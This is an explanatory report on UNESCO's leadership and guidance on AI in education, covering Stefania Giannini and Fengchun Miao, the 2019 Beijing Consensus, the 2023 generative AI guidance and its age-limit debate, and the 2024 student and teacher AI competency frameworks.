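# UNESCO's leadership on AI in education: Stefania Giannini, Fengchun Miao and their work

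## Who has led UNESCO's work on AI in education, and what can they decide?

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is the Paris-based UN agency responsible for education. Its members are states. The Education Sector, part of UNESCO's permanent staff, or secretariat, runs the education programme. It coordinates work on the UN's education goal for 2030, helps ministries write policy and publishes guidance. Since 2019 it has issued much of the international advice on artificial intelligence in schools and universities. Stefania Giannini, an Italian linguist and former education minister, headed the sector from 2018 to 2026. Fengchun Miao, who came to UNESCO from a research centre under China's education ministry, led the unit that drafted its main texts on AI.

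### From the member states to the technical unit

UNESCO's powers come from a treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which governments first adopted in London in 1945. Each member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every two years to set the main lines of work and decide on the programme. Between sessions, an Executive Board of 58 elected states oversees how the Director-General carries out that programme. The General Conference appoints the Director-General on the Board's nomination.

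The posts below the Director-General are administrative. The Director-General chooses the Assistant Director-General for Education, who heads the Education Sector. Division directors report to the Assistant Director-General, and the chiefs of units and sections report to the directors. Giannini answered to a Director-General chosen by the member states, and Miao's unit was two levels below her.

The Constitution also limits everyone in this chain. It bars UNESCO from intervening in matters "essentially within" the "domestic jurisdiction" of member states, partly to protect their educational systems. What a country teaches and which software its schools buy are clearly domestic matters. UNESCO can advise on both, and a ministry can ask it for help, but it cannot give orders.

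The best description of Giannini's old job is the vacancy notice for her successor, UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Education*. It was the second advertisement for the post, with a deadline of 3 March 2026. The holder works under the authority of the Director-General on a two-year renewable contract. The duties include:

- setting the sector's strategy and running its programme, in line with what the governing bodies have decided;
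- overseeing the education institutes, among them those for statistics, educational planning and lifelong learning;
- building partnerships with governments, development banks, companies and foundations;
- representing UNESCO at international meetings.

These are considerable powers inside the organisation. According to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Stefania Giannini appointed Assistant Director General for Education at UNESCO*, the sector accounted for more than a third of UNESCO's budget and had seven specialised institutes when she took office. Global Teacher Prize's *Stefania Giannini*, a later biography, puts her staff at 1,000.

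AI does not appear in the notice. The closest item is "digital transformation", listed with innovation and resilience among the things the sector should foster. A head of sector with no interest in AI could perform every duty UNESCO listed, so the amount of AI work during Giannini's tenure probably depended more on her priorities and the unit she inherited than on the duties of the office. Her successor is free to do more or less AI work.

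### Two careers

Giannini spent two decades as an academic before she entered politics. She became a professor at the University for Foreigners of Perugia in 1991 and, according to IE University's *Chairs & Speakers*, held chairs there in phonetics and phonology, sociolinguistics, and then linguistics. She was the university's rector from 2004 to 2012. In February 2013 she won a seat in the Italian Senate for Civic Choice, Mario Monti's party. A year later she became minister of education, universities and research in Matteo Renzi's government, and she served until 2016. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Director-General Names New Members to Senior Management Team*, she advised Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, from October 2017.

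The Italian Delegation to UNESCO's *Stefania Giannini appointed UNESCO Assistant Director-General for Education* welcomed the announcement of Giannini's appointment in March 2018, while the European Training Foundation's *Ms Stefania Giannini* dates it to May 2018, presumably because she started work then. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Stefania Giannini* says she was at UNESCO until 2026 and is now at the company Efekta Education.

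Giannini was not a technologist, but her formal training in linguistics proved relevant to AI. In *Generative AI and the future of education*, a paper she signed alone, Giannini (2023) mentioned this training after describing AI as at least feigning a command of language with some skill. She called language the "linchpin" of human civilization.

Miao has worked on computers in schools for most of his career. Before joining UNESCO, he was director-general of the National Research Centre for Computer Education, under China's Ministry of Education. The Council of Europe's speaker biography, *Fengchun Miao*, lists his responsibilities there as policy on information and communication technology (ICT) in education and the curriculum standards for teaching it. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Competencies for Schools and Higher Education Institutions* (2026), a page for his May 2026 keynote, adds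 that he led the introduction of AI into the Chinese school curriculum and has been a chief at UNESCO since 2011. He is also a professor at Beijing Normal University, on leave for the UNESCO job.

A Council of Europe biography lists Miao as Chief of the Unit for ICT in Education. WISE's *Fengchun Miao*, a later biography from an education foundation in Qatar, lists the same unit as Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Education. Besides the unit's drafting work, Miao organised four international forums on AI and education between 2019 and 2022, ran UNESCO's annual conference on technology in education, managed a UNESCO prize in the field and coordinated policy support to more than 70 countries. The posts and dates in these biographies are probably sound, but speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the claims about influence need other evidence.

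### Who did what on the 2023 guidance

*Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, which UNESCO released on 7 September 2023, shows how the hierarchy worked on one publication. It covers AI that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. In the acknowledgements, UNESCO credits Giannini with leading the work and Sobhi Tawil, who headed the division that included Miao's unit, with directing it. Miao led the drafting and wrote the text with Wayne Holmes, a researcher at University College London, and both are its named authors.

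Acknowledgements of this kind credit "leadership" to whoever heads the sector, so the credit is good evidence that Giannini was answerable for the guidance but weak evidence that she shaped any given page of it. Her visible role was to argue for the text. Beijing Normal University's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* includes no drafting history, but it presents the case she made for the guidance in 2023, alongside that of Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General. Miao, by contrast, had a large say in the content but needed his superiors' backing to publish it under UNESCO's name.

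### The change of leadership in 2025 and 2026

Azoulay, who had appointed Giannini, left in November 2025. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK National Commission for UNESCO, reported that the General Conference elected Khaled El-Enany of Egypt to succeed Azoulay with 172 of 174 votes. El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former minister of tourism and antiquities, took office on 15 November for a four-year term. In January 2026 he named a new deputy and two new assistant directors-general. CGTN reported that UNESCO announced on 2 April that Chen Qun of China would head education. Giannini's replacement appears to be part of a general change of team, and there is no sign that it was related to AI policy.

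Chen is a physicist. UNESCO-ICHEI's *Professor Qun Chen appointed as UNESCO Assistant Director-General for Education* (2026), a repost of UNESCO's own statement, describes a career spent almost entirely in Shanghai. He was vice-president and then, from 2012 to 2018, president of East China Normal University, where he also held a UNESCO chair in teacher education. From 2017 to 2023 he was a deputy mayor of Shanghai, with education among his responsibilities. His scientific background fits the vacancy notice, in which UNESCO, oddly, asked for extensive experience in scientific research and gave the head of education a task in the natural sciences.

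As a city official, Chen also had a key role in founding the UNESCO International Institute for STEM Education (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in Shanghai, which UNESCO inaugurated in September 2025. According to CGTN's *UNESCO STEM education institute established in Shanghai* (2025), its "category 1" status makes it legally part of UNESCO and of its programme and budget. As Assistant Director-General, Chen now oversees UNESCO's category 1 education institutes, including this one.

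He is the second Chinese head of the sector in recent times, after Qian Tang, who held the post before Giannini's eight years. China Daily's *Tang Qian* (2015) reports that Tang became acting head in November 2009 and Assistant Director-General in April 2010. A farewell interview published by the GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education, also dates his appointment to 2010 and adds that he joined UNESCO in 1993. A library record for a UNESCO (2018) publication with a foreword by Tang gives his term as 2010 to 2018. If Miao did arrive in 2011, he joined under Tang.

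### Miao's present post

Miao's current title is hard to establish. By 7 July 2025, Shafika Isaacs had what sounds like his job. ITU's *WSIS Action Line C7 E-learning* (2025), the programme of a UNESCO session at a United Nations forum, lists her as Chief of Section for Technology and AI in Education at UNESCO's Paris headquarters. Isaacs is a South African specialist in digital learning who had contributed to UNESCO's AI competency framework for teachers. She has the same title in UN News' *‘We need to dismantle the myths’ surrounding AI in education* (2026), a podcast of 27 January, and in eLearning Africa's *Shafika Isaacs*, a speaker page for a conference in May 2027.

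Event organisers have meanwhile gone on giving Miao several different titles:

| Where | Date | Title given to Miao |
|---|---|---|
| University of Jordan's *Keynote Speakers* | 2025 | Lead, AI and Futures of Education |
| University of Hong Kong, heading | May 2026 | Chief, Unit for Technology and AI in Education, Paris |
| University of Hong Kong, biography | May 2026 | "Chief Education" of the STEM institute |
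| MENA HELF's *Dr. Fengchun Miao* | September 2026 | Chief of the Unit for Technology and AI in Education, Paris |

Some of these are weak evidence. The September 2026 entry, for a higher education conference in Dubai, repeats phrases from the old Council of Europe biography, including "future e-schools", so the organisers probably reused an old text. The Hong Kong page contradicts itself, and its abstract describes a talk by a different speaker. Miao's slide deck, *Human-centred AI competency development*, is no help either because it gives his affiliation only as UNESCO.

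Miao most likely handed over the unit by mid-2025, stayed in Paris for a time as lead on AI and the futures of education, and then moved to the Shanghai institute. The timing fits, since according to Wang (2026), in *Institute to boost STEM education*, the institute formally began operations on 14 May 2026, when its governing board first met, and Miao spoke in Hong Kong the next day. But the claim that he moved to Shanghai rests on a single line of a carelessly written page, and UNESCO's own pages do not settle it. He can safely be described as the former chief of the unit, but his present title is uncertain.

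### What "non-binding" means

The Education Sector's publications on AI are all non-binding. They recommend action but create no legal duties and carry no penalties. In its 2023 guidance, for example, UNESCO proposed that governments consider an age threshold for the independent use of generative AI. The proposal has force only if a parliament or ministry writes a threshold into its own rules and somebody enforces it. A ministry that ignores it does not have to explain itself to UNESCO. The guidance also sets out requirements for technology companies, which likewise bind a company only where national law already does.

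UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector prepared the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the General Conference adopted in November 2021. That sector has its own assistant director-general, who was Nada Al-Nashif of Jordan when Giannini arrived in 2018. People often confuse the Recommendation with the Education Sector's own work on AI, which is understandable because the Recommendation has a chapter on education and research, and Miao represented the Education Sector on UNESCO's internal taskforce on AI.

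The Recommendation also has a different standing from the 2023 guidance. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a "recommendation" is a formal category of text that the General Conference adopts by majority vote, whereas an international convention needs two thirds. Each member state must submit a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year, and the General Conference receives reports on what states have done about it. Governments may still decline to follow the content, so the Recommendation is non-binding, like the guidance. But the guidance went through none of these steps. It is expert advice from the secretariat, and its influence depends on how useful ministries find it.

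Governments sometimes endorse texts on AI in education that have not gone through the General Conference. 穆 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, a news item in China's national education newspaper, reports that ministers and delegates from 23 countries adopted a statement with eight priorities in September 2026 at Digital Learning Week, UNESCO's annual conference on technology in education. Among other things, they undertook to build their own capacity to evaluate the AI systems their schools use, to monitor them and to stop using them where necessary. These are political promises by the participating governments only, and the constitutional duties to submit a text to national authorities and report back do not apply to them.

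## What has UNESCO told governments to do about AI in schools and universities?

UNESCO's advice on AI in education started with a conference it held with the Chinese government in Beijing from 16 to 18 May 2019. The participants included 50 ministers and vice-ministers and about 500 representatives of member states, UN agencies, universities, civil society and companies. They adopted the *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), which expresses the participants' views and did not go through UNESCO's General Conference.

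### The Beijing Consensus

The Consensus has 44 numbered paragraphs. The first seven set out principles, the next 25 make recommendations to governments and others in member states, the next six are for international organisations, and the last six are requests to UNESCO's Director-General. The wording is mild, as governments should only "consider implementing" the actions, in line with their own laws and policies.

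The participants clearly wanted more AI in education. They committed themselves to policies aimed at the "systematic integration of AI and education", which they hoped would speed progress towards the UN's education goal. Among other things, they recommended that governments:

- use AI to improve the data systems with which ministries run schools;
- adjust curricula to promote the "in-depth integration" of AI;
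- apply AI to adaptive learning, in which software adjusts the material to each student, and to large-scale and remote assessment;
- train a "massive pool" of local AI professionals.

All this guidance is meant to follow a human-centred approach. In the 2019 version, people should control AI, and its purpose should be to serve them and enhance their capacities. Developers should design it to be ethical, non-discriminatory, equitable, transparent and open to audit. The participants also wanted its effects on people and society monitored, but did not say who should do this.

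The participants said that human interaction must remain at the core of education and that teachers "cannot be displaced by machines". The statement about teachers makes more sense as a description of what governments should not allow than as a prediction, because it appears next to a call to protect teachers' rights and working conditions, and teachers would not need protection from displacement if it could not happen.

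The provisions on data and bias are more concrete. The participants recognised that bias can enter through the data used to train a system, the data it takes in, and the way people build and use its algorithms. They asked governments to pass comprehensive data protection laws covering the use and reuse of learners' data, and to adapt their rules or write new ones so that companies and schools develop and use AI tools responsibly. They also acknowledged a dilemma between open access to data and privacy but did not resolve it, and elsewhere they recommended that ministries collect and process more data.

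Paragraph 31 is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the text, because in it the participants noted a "lack of systematic studies" on the effects of AI in education. Some of their recommendations allow for this. For example, they said schools should run pilot tests and use AI tools for well-defined tasks where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. But they also told governments to adopt AI platforms and learning analytics as "key technologies" for lifelong learning, without making this conditional on evidence of benefit.

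Two years later, Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021) turned the Consensus into a handbook for policy-makers, *AI and education*. They introduced the technology, assessed its benefits and risks, surveyed national policies and made more detailed recommendations, such as criteria for checking vendors' claims. They were blunter about the evidence than the Consensus had been, writing that "we simply do not have sufficient evidence" and that novelty might explain some of the apparent success of AI tools. They were also less sure about the future of teachers. They thought machines were unlikely to replace teachers "any time soon", but that the teacher's role would shrink as AI took over transmitting knowledge.

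### Giannini's case for control

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and students could use it without their school having to adopt it. At an online meeting of education ministers that UNESCO convened in May 2023, Giannini called for urgent action to ensure new AI technologies entered education "on our terms" (UN Geneva, 2023). She set out the full argument in her July paper on generative AI and a shorter version in an August opinion piece for Euronews.

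Her central comparison is between a chatbot and a textbook. It can be set out as five premises:

1. Before a textbook reaches pupils, officials usually check its accuracy, its suitability for their age, its teaching methods and its cultural and social suitability, which includes bias. In many places teachers and civil society groups inspect it too.
2. In most countries, a generative AI tool can enter a classroom with far fewer checks, and often with none.
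3. The tool is at least as risky as the book. It makes factual errors, it can manipulate users, children are easier to manipulate than adults, and even its developers do not fully understand it.
4. Companies cannot do the checking themselves, because they have a conflict of interest.
5. Governments are able to restrict technologies that are dangerous or too new, and have done so before.

Giannini therefore concluded that education ministries should examine AI tools against similar criteria, and some additional ones, before schools deploy them at scale. Until then, she recommended caution. She was more forceful in the newspaper version, *Is it fair that a new textbook requires far more approval*, where she wrote that if the creators do not know why their models invent facts, "we must halt right now and pause for thought". She did not ask for a permanent ban in either text, and in both she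 accepted that AI could help learners and teachers.

The first two premises hold for countries where the state approves textbooks but are weaker elsewhere. In England, schools choose their books without state approval, so a lack of approval for chatbots is not unusual there. The fourth premise is sound, although a company's own tests can still be useful if an independent body checks them.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that a general-purpose chatbot is not much like a textbook. A reviewer can read every page of a textbook, but can only sample a chatbot's answers and estimate how often they are wrong, because the answers differ between users and may change from one day to the next. How well a chatbot teaches also depends largely on the task the teacher sets and what the pupil types. In these respects it is more like a search engine or a private tutor, and no ministry approves every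 web page or everything a tutor says.

Giannini partly answered this when she wrote that a search engine ranks pages made mostly by people, while a chatbot gives a single answer that seems much more authoritative and that nobody can trace to a human mind. That is a good reason to examine chatbots more closely than search engines, but also to examine them differently, more as schools vet a tutor. Schools check a tutor's qualifications and conduct before the lessons begin and watch the tutor's work afterwards.

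Vetting probably couldn't keep up with AI models if it followed the timetable of textbook approval. A company can change the model behind a product overnight and keep the name, and the approval would then apply to something that pupils no longer use. A ministry could instead approve products against standing requirements on data, age and filtering, oblige suppliers to report major changes, repeat a fixed set of tests after each one and withdraw approval from products that fail. This takes skilled staff, which Giannini admitted governments lacked, citing a report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work in government. She also called textbook approval only a "rudimentary" blueprint, which is fair, because the comparison shows that a check is missing but gives little guidance on how to design one.

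Her comparison with the internet and mobile phones is also less helpful than it looks. She pointed out that schools did not welcome them immediately, but much of that delay was due to the cost of buying equipment. A pupil who already has a phone can open a chatbot at no extra cost, at home as well as at school, so a ministry's approval would govern only part of pupils' use.

### The survey of 450 institutions

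Giannini supported her case with a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, which found that fewer than 10% had developed institutional policies or formal guidance on generative AI (infoDOCKET, *UNESCO mobilizes education ministers from around the world for a co-ordinated response*, 2023).

The sample was not random. Saito, an international coordinator at UNESCO, asked national coordinators to pass the questionnaire to schools in UNESCO's own network, for a head or a teacher to answer. These schools may be more attentive to UNESCO's concerns than most, in which case the true share was even lower. ChatGPT was also only about six months old, and few institutions write a policy that quickly. The finding is good evidence that formal rules were rare in the spring of 2023, but the exact percentage means little. It also doesn't measure how many schools were using the tools, which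 Giannini would need to know to support her argument about the speed of adoption.

Later figures are higher but hard to compare. According to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*, a 2025 UNESCO survey found that 19% of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* reports that nearly two-thirds of universities either have guidance or are developing it. That figure covers only institutions that host a UNESCO Chair or belong to one of its university networks, and UNESCO surveyed the chairholders and network coordinators. The two figures may well come from the same survey. Neither includes schools, which the 2023 survey did, and a formal policy is a stricter test than a policy or guidance.

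### Seven steps for governments

UNESCO published the 2023 guidance that September, and its third chapter deals with regulation. Miao and Holmes began it with the human-centred approach, which they extended from the design of AI to its government. In their version the approach requires regulation that secures human agency, transparency and public accountability. They then proposed seven steps:

1. Adopt a data protection law, or join a regional one, along the lines of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They cited a count of 137 out of 194 countries with data protection and privacy legislation.
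2. Adopt or revise a national AI strategy that involves the whole government, and pay for it. Some 67 countries had such a strategy or planned one by early 2023.
3. Turn ethical principles for AI into specific rules, and implement them.
4. Adjust or enforce copyright law, both for the protected works that companies use to train models and for what the models produce. The US Copyright Office, for example, had taken the position that copyright protects only the products of human creativity.
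5. Write rules specifically for generative AI. In July 2023 China was the only country they could name that had issued official ones.
6. Build the capacity of teachers, researchers and institutions to use generative AI properly.
7. Think through the long-term implications for what students should learn, how schools should assess them and how researchers should work.

An education minister can act directly on only the last two steps. The first five need a parliament, a justice ministry or a data protection authority. The guidance is therefore largely advice to whole governments, which UNESCO delivers through education ministries, its usual partners. This is sensible, since a school cannot fix copyright law, but it means a ministry could agree with every step and still be unable to carry out most of them.

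### Who should do what

Miao and Holmes divided the rules among four groups, giving government regulators the widest task. Regulators should coordinate the ministries involved, align new rules with existing laws, and assess AI services before deployment and throughout their use. They should sort applications by risk, as the European Union proposed in its AI Act, banning those with unacceptable risks and placing special rules on high-risk ones. They should also protect privacy, set and enforce an age limit, and leave room for local innovation. Their duties also cover national ownership of data, because Miao and Holmes feared that countries with little data of their own would become dependent on a few large foreign companies, which would profit from the data their citizens produced.

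Providers, meaning the companies that build and offer the tools, have the longest list. Among other duties, they should:

- accept responsibility for keeping their services lawful and ethical;
- use training data from legitimate sources, and personal data only with consent;
- prevent discriminatory output, and label content that AI has generated;
- explain their data and methods to public authorities;
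- state whom a tool is suitable for, and be open about its limits and foreseeable risks;
- offer users a way to complain and obtain a remedy, and report unlawful use.

The duty to explain is the hardest to meet. In the preceding chapter, Miao and Holmes themselves described the models as unexplainable, because nobody can trace an output through billions of numerical weights. A company can disclose where its data came from and how it trained a model, but it cannot fully explain why the model gave one pupil a wrong answer. A small country also has little power to force such disclosures from a foreign company, which may prefer to withdraw the product.

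Schools, universities and education authorities decide which tools to adopt. Miao and Holmes asked them to audit algorithms, data and outputs as best they can, and to check that a tool is proportionate to its purpose and does no foreseeable harm. They also asked them to watch for long-term effects on critical thinking and creativity, and to consider setting their own age restrictions. Few schools can audit an algorithm that its owner keeps secret, so in practice the duty probably means trying out a tool with typical pupils' questions and reading the supplier's terms on data.

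Individual users have the lightest duties. They should know the terms they agree to, avoid using AI to harm other people's reputations or rights, and tell the regulator about applications that break the rules.

### Thirteen, sixteen and the press release

The age limit attracted the most attention, and UNESCO's publicity distorted it. The September 2023 press release, which the GCED Clearinghouse reproduces, said that the guidance "sets an age limit of 13" for classroom use of AI tools. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* (2023) said only that governments should consider such a limit.

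Miao and Holmes wrote that the minimum age for independent conversations with AI platforms should be 13. They noted that ChatGPT's terms required users to be at least 13, with a parent's permission below 18, and that the threshold of 13 came from a 1998 US law on children's online privacy. Many commentators thought 13 too young. Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data at 16 by default, although EU countries may lower the age to 13. Euronews (2023) reported that UNESCO wanted countries to "carefully consider – and publicly deliberate –" the right threshold.

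The guidance therefore advises countries to set the age limit no lower than 13, and a country that chose 16 would be following that advice. In the press release, 13 became the limit itself and applied to classroom use. A teacher who puts a chatbot on the screen and discusses its answers with ten-year-olds would break the rule in the press release. The same lesson is compatible with the guidance, because no child is talking to the chatbot alone.

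The age threshold of 13 has a weak basis. Legislators chose it to regulate the collection of children's data, long before chatbots existed, and Miao and Holmes cited no research showing that a 13-year-old can safely talk to a chatbot alone. They were more careful about enforcement, asking governments to decide whether a child's own statement of age is enough, and to make providers responsible for verification and parents responsible for supervision.

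### An AI coach for basic skills

The fifth chapter of the guidance covers uses that Miao and Holmes considered promising but unproven. For each, they set out the suitable subjects, the expected result, the choice of tool, what users need, the human teaching method and the risks. One of these uses is generative AI as a one-to-one coach for foundational skills, such as speaking and writing a language, arithmetic, drawing and basic coding. They defended "drill and practice" against its reputation as outdated, arguing that children still need these skills and that AI might be good at helping them practise at their own pace.

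A pupil learning French, for example, might ask a chatbot to hold a conversation about an everyday topic and correct mistakes, then write a short text and ask for suggestions. Miao and Holmes attached several conditions to this kind of use. The tool should be accessible locally and, ideally, tested by the authorities. An age limit should apply to conversations that children hold alone. The pupil should want to practise, and should be able to question the chatbot's suggestions and check whether they are right.

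The teacher's role is to choose the tool, suggest prompts and make sure that practice with the machine leads back to conversation with people. The risks include language that is wrong for the culture or situation, stereotypes, formulaic writing and fewer chances to talk to people. On coding, Miao and Holmes added that a child who is always given a solution may never learn to define a problem.

These conditions are reasonable, but the last one is hardest for the pupils who most need a coach. A beginner in French cannot judge whether a correction is right, and a child who struggles with arithmetic is unlikely to catch an arithmetical error. The teacher therefore has to do the checking, although much of the appeal of a personal coach was that the teacher would not have to be there. The coach seems better suited to older pupils who know the basics and want more practice. Beginners would need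 either close supervision or a tool that someone else had shown to be reliable.

### What has gone out of date

The first two chapters, on how generative AI works and the controversies around it, are partly out of date. Miao and Holmes wrote that generative AI could not produce new ideas or solutions to real-world problems. AI systems have since found original proofs in mathematics, so this is no longer true. They treated text and image generators separately, but leading models now handle both. They had in mind a person who types a request and reads the reply, while current systems can also work as agents, using software to carry out long tasks.

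Most of the advice still applies. Data protection for children, age limits, labelling and complaints procedures are needed however good the model is. The case for the French pupil's coach has changed, though, because errors in basic grammar and arithmetic are now much rarer. That makes wrong corrections less of a worry but dependence more of one, since a tool that is nearly always right gives a pupil less reason to think first. The bigger gap is that Miao and Holmes wrote their rules mainly for the content a tool generates, so schools will find little in them on how to deal with agents that can log in to a learning platform and complete a pupil's coursework.

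### From adoption to regulation

Only two of the 25 recommendations to governments in the 2019 Beijing Consensus, paragraphs 29 and 30, call for new or revised regulation. In 2023 Miao and Holmes put regulation first and discussed classroom uses only after two chapters on rules and policy. The most likely explanation is that pupils were by then using chatbots that no ministry had chosen. In 2019 AI in education mostly meant products that a ministry or school chose to buy, so governments could control how quickly it was adopted, and the participants in Beijing worried that governments would move too slowly.

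Only the emphasis has changed. The participants in Beijing had already asked for data protection laws, and the 2023 guidance still has a whole chapter on creative uses of AI. All the texts also take a human-centred approach, give teachers a central place and note that evidence is thin. The human-centred principle has lasted partly because it rules out so little. A government can use "AI should enhance human capacities" to justify giving the French pupil a coach, because practice builds skill, or withholding it, because the pupil might come to rely on it. To choose, the government needs to know which capacities a pupil of a given age should have, and UNESCO did not set these out in detail until 2024.

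## What do the AI competency frameworks ask students and teachers to learn?

The participants in Beijing called for AI literacy in 2019, but few countries had acted when Miao's unit asked UNESCO's member states what they taught. The unit's 2022 mapping of government-endorsed school AI curricula found that 11 countries had one and four more were developing one. In a separate UNESCO survey of governments, which Miao and Holmes cited in the 2023 guidance, only seven countries reported having or developing an AI framework or training programme for teachers: China, Finland, Georgia, Qatar, Spain, Thailand and Türkiye.

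Both counts rely on government reports, so they miss countries that did not answer and courses that schools or charities ran without official approval. But even if the true numbers were three or four times as high, most countries would have had nothing official for either group.

UNESCO responded with two competency frameworks, which list, by level, the knowledge, skills and values that students and teachers should acquire. UNESCO launched both during Digital Learning Week 2024, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*. Miao wrote the student framework with Kelly Shiohira, an education researcher, and the teacher framework with Mutlu Cukurova of University College London.

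### The two grids

The student framework has 12 competencies, from four dimensions at three levels:

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI techniques and applications | AI system design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Human agency | Embodied ethics | AI foundations | Problem scoping |
| Apply | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | Architecture design |
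| Create | AI society citizenship | Ethics by design | Creating AI tools | Iteration and feedback loops |

The teacher framework has 15, because it drops system design and adds two dimensions about the job itself:

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI foundations and applications | AI pedagogy | AI for professional development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Human agency | Ethical principles | Basic AI techniques and applications | AI-assisted teaching | Lifelong professional learning |
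| Deepen | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | AI-pedagogy integration | Organisational learning |
| Create | Social responsibility | Co-creating ethical rules | Creating with AI | AI-enhanced pedagogical transformation | Professional transformation |

Both frameworks begin with a human-centred mindset, which they describe more specifically than UNESCO's earlier texts. Students first learn that people lead and control AI. They then study the legal duties of those who build AI or use it to make decisions about people, and finally their own responsibilities as citizens. At the first level, teachers also learn that relying too much on AI weakens thinking skills, and how to guard against this.

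The student framework lists what pupils should know about AI and be able to do with it. It does not list what they should be able to do without it, such as holding a conversation or doing sums in their heads, so it does not settle whether a pupil should have an AI coach for French. Its levels are not tied to ages either, so a ministry has to work out for itself how to spread the content over the school years. Miao left this as an open question on the slides for his May 2026 keynote in Hong Kong, marking it with three question marks.

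### Ethics of AI, level by level

At the Understand level, pupils should learn why AI leads to ethical conflicts, work through six ethical principles in concrete situations and adopt those principles themselves. The framework calls this "embodied ethics". A French class might discuss a chatbot that flags an expression from Senegal as a mistake. A pupil at this level could suggest that the model was trained mainly on texts written in France, explain who is disadvantaged, and debate what the tool should do instead. At the Acquire level, teachers need to know real cases, the basic principles and how they relate to regulations. They should also advocate for inclusion, which in this class might mean refusing to let the chatbot's correction count towards a pupil's grade.

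At the Apply level, pupils should follow the principles out of habit, discipline their own use of AI and know the local rules. For example, the French pupil might remove names and addresses from a text before practising with the chatbot, and afterwards note which sentences it had changed. The teacher's Deepen level covers the main threats to safety and a teacher's legal duties. Miao distinguishes "safety by design", which depends on the company, from "safety by use", which depends on the people in the classroom. A teacher who understood the difference would check the tool's age limit and data terms before the lesson and set a task that gave pupils no reason to type in anything private.

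At the Create level, the student and teacher frameworks set different goals. Pupils should be able to judge the ethical choices behind existing AI systems, make such choices in their own designs and support regulation that requires them. For example, a group planning a small tool that comments on French homework would have to decide whose writing to train it on, whether to store pupils' work and how a pupil could challenge a correction. Teachers should be able to study AI's effects on society, read the platforms' advice to users critically and help to write or amend rules. The group's teacher might revise the school's policy on AI in homework, ideally with the pupils who had tried to design the tool.

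### Why pupils should build AI as well as use it

A quarter of the student framework is about designing AI systems, and another part is about creating AI tools. This is unusual for a framework meant for all pupils, since schools often teach the safe use of a technology without teaching pupils to build it.

Part of Miao's reason for teaching design is civic. He wants "co-creators of AI tools, not only passive prompters", and many of the design goals are about judgement. In problem scoping, students first learn when AI should not be used. The last level includes criticising a system and improving, reconfiguring or shutting it down. The argument is plausible, because a pupil who has trained even a small model on bad data has seen why such systems go wrong. But pupils could learn much of this by testing other people's systems, which takes less time and equipment. The civic argument justifies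 some building, though probably not a whole dimension of the framework.

Miao also has an economic and political reason. On one slide he calls AI a "divisive intellectual infrastructure", warns of "AI-driven colonization" and speaks of reclaiming "intellectual sovereignty". He and Holmes raised a similar concern in 2023 about countries that supply data to foreign companies. A country whose schools produce only users of AI will presumably remain dependent on other countries' systems.

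China is his main example of the alternative. Beijing's guidelines for grades 1 to 12 start with basic concepts and skills and go on to algorithms, machine learning and system design, with a strand on AI and society throughout. The University of Hong Kong's biography of Miao partly credits his earlier work on China's school curriculum for the recent boom in Chinese AI models.

The evidence for that is weak. On a slide about how China produces AI talent, Miao cites a 2022 figure of 47% from the think tank MacroPolo's tracker and lists school courses among the causes. But the national curriculum standard for grades 1 to 9 dates from 2022, so nobody in that year's figures can have learned from it. Some may have taken an AI course in upper secondary school under older standards. Universities, salaries and the size of the population are more likely explanations. Miao also claims on another slide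 that the long-term impact of education on AI competency has been "verified", which goes too far.

Building software has also become easier since 2024, because a pupil can now describe a tool to an AI model and have it write the program. This makes the programming goals less important. The problem-scoping and testing goals remain relevant because deciding what the tool should do and checking whether it works are still hard.

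### Schools without computers or trained teachers

How realistic these expectations are depends on which level a country aims for. Miao describes Understand as AI literacy for citizens, Apply as the "exit mastery level" for all students and Create as extended outcomes for elective courses. His slides list 24 goals for the first two levels, so every school leaver should have met them. They include data modelling, age-appropriate programming and technical knowledge of how to build an AI system.

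Miao expects less of teachers than of students. In the teacher framework, the Acquire level is for all teachers, Deepen is for "master teachers" and Create is for "expert teachers". The levels of the two frameworks are not strictly equivalent, but both put "safe and responsible use" at the middle level. Every pupil is supposed to master it, but it is a training goal only for master teachers, so an ordinary teacher who fully met UNESCO's expectations could be a level behind the class. The problem is worse in system design, which the teacher framework does not cover. Miao proposes developing specialist AI teachers to teach it. Large cities may manage this, but a rural school that already lacks a mathematics teacher will not.

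A lack of computers is less of an obstacle at the first level. Pupils can learn about human agency with basic equipment or in "unplugged" lessons, which need no devices, and the French class could discuss the Senegalese expression from a printed page. The Apply level requires computers, because students can't learn data analysis or programming properly without them. Miao suggests open-source tools and data, which save on licences but not on hardware or electricity.

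Miao acknowledges these problems. He lists barriers that include teachers' more pressing priorities, a lack of guidance and support, and outdated or broken infrastructure. He tells governments to check the tools and weigh AI against their other priorities before they promote it to teachers. He also says that teachers should not be held accountable for conditions outside their duties, which is a good answer to a ministry that hands out the framework and then blames teachers for the results. His advice on priorities means that a poor country could sensibly settle for the Understand level and spend the rest of the money on reading, although Miao wants more than that for all students.

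### Can these competencies be measured?

Teachers can easily test some of the goals, for example by asking pupils which local rules apply to a chatbot or having them compare two tools on the same task. Other goals are almost impossible to test, such as the "internalization" of ethical principles, a "sense of self-actualization as an AI citizen" and pupils' identities as co-creators, all of which appear in Miao's slides. A pupil can write a good essay about any of these without believing what it says. Habitual compliance with ethical principles is also hard to observe, because pupils behave differently when they know someone is marking them.

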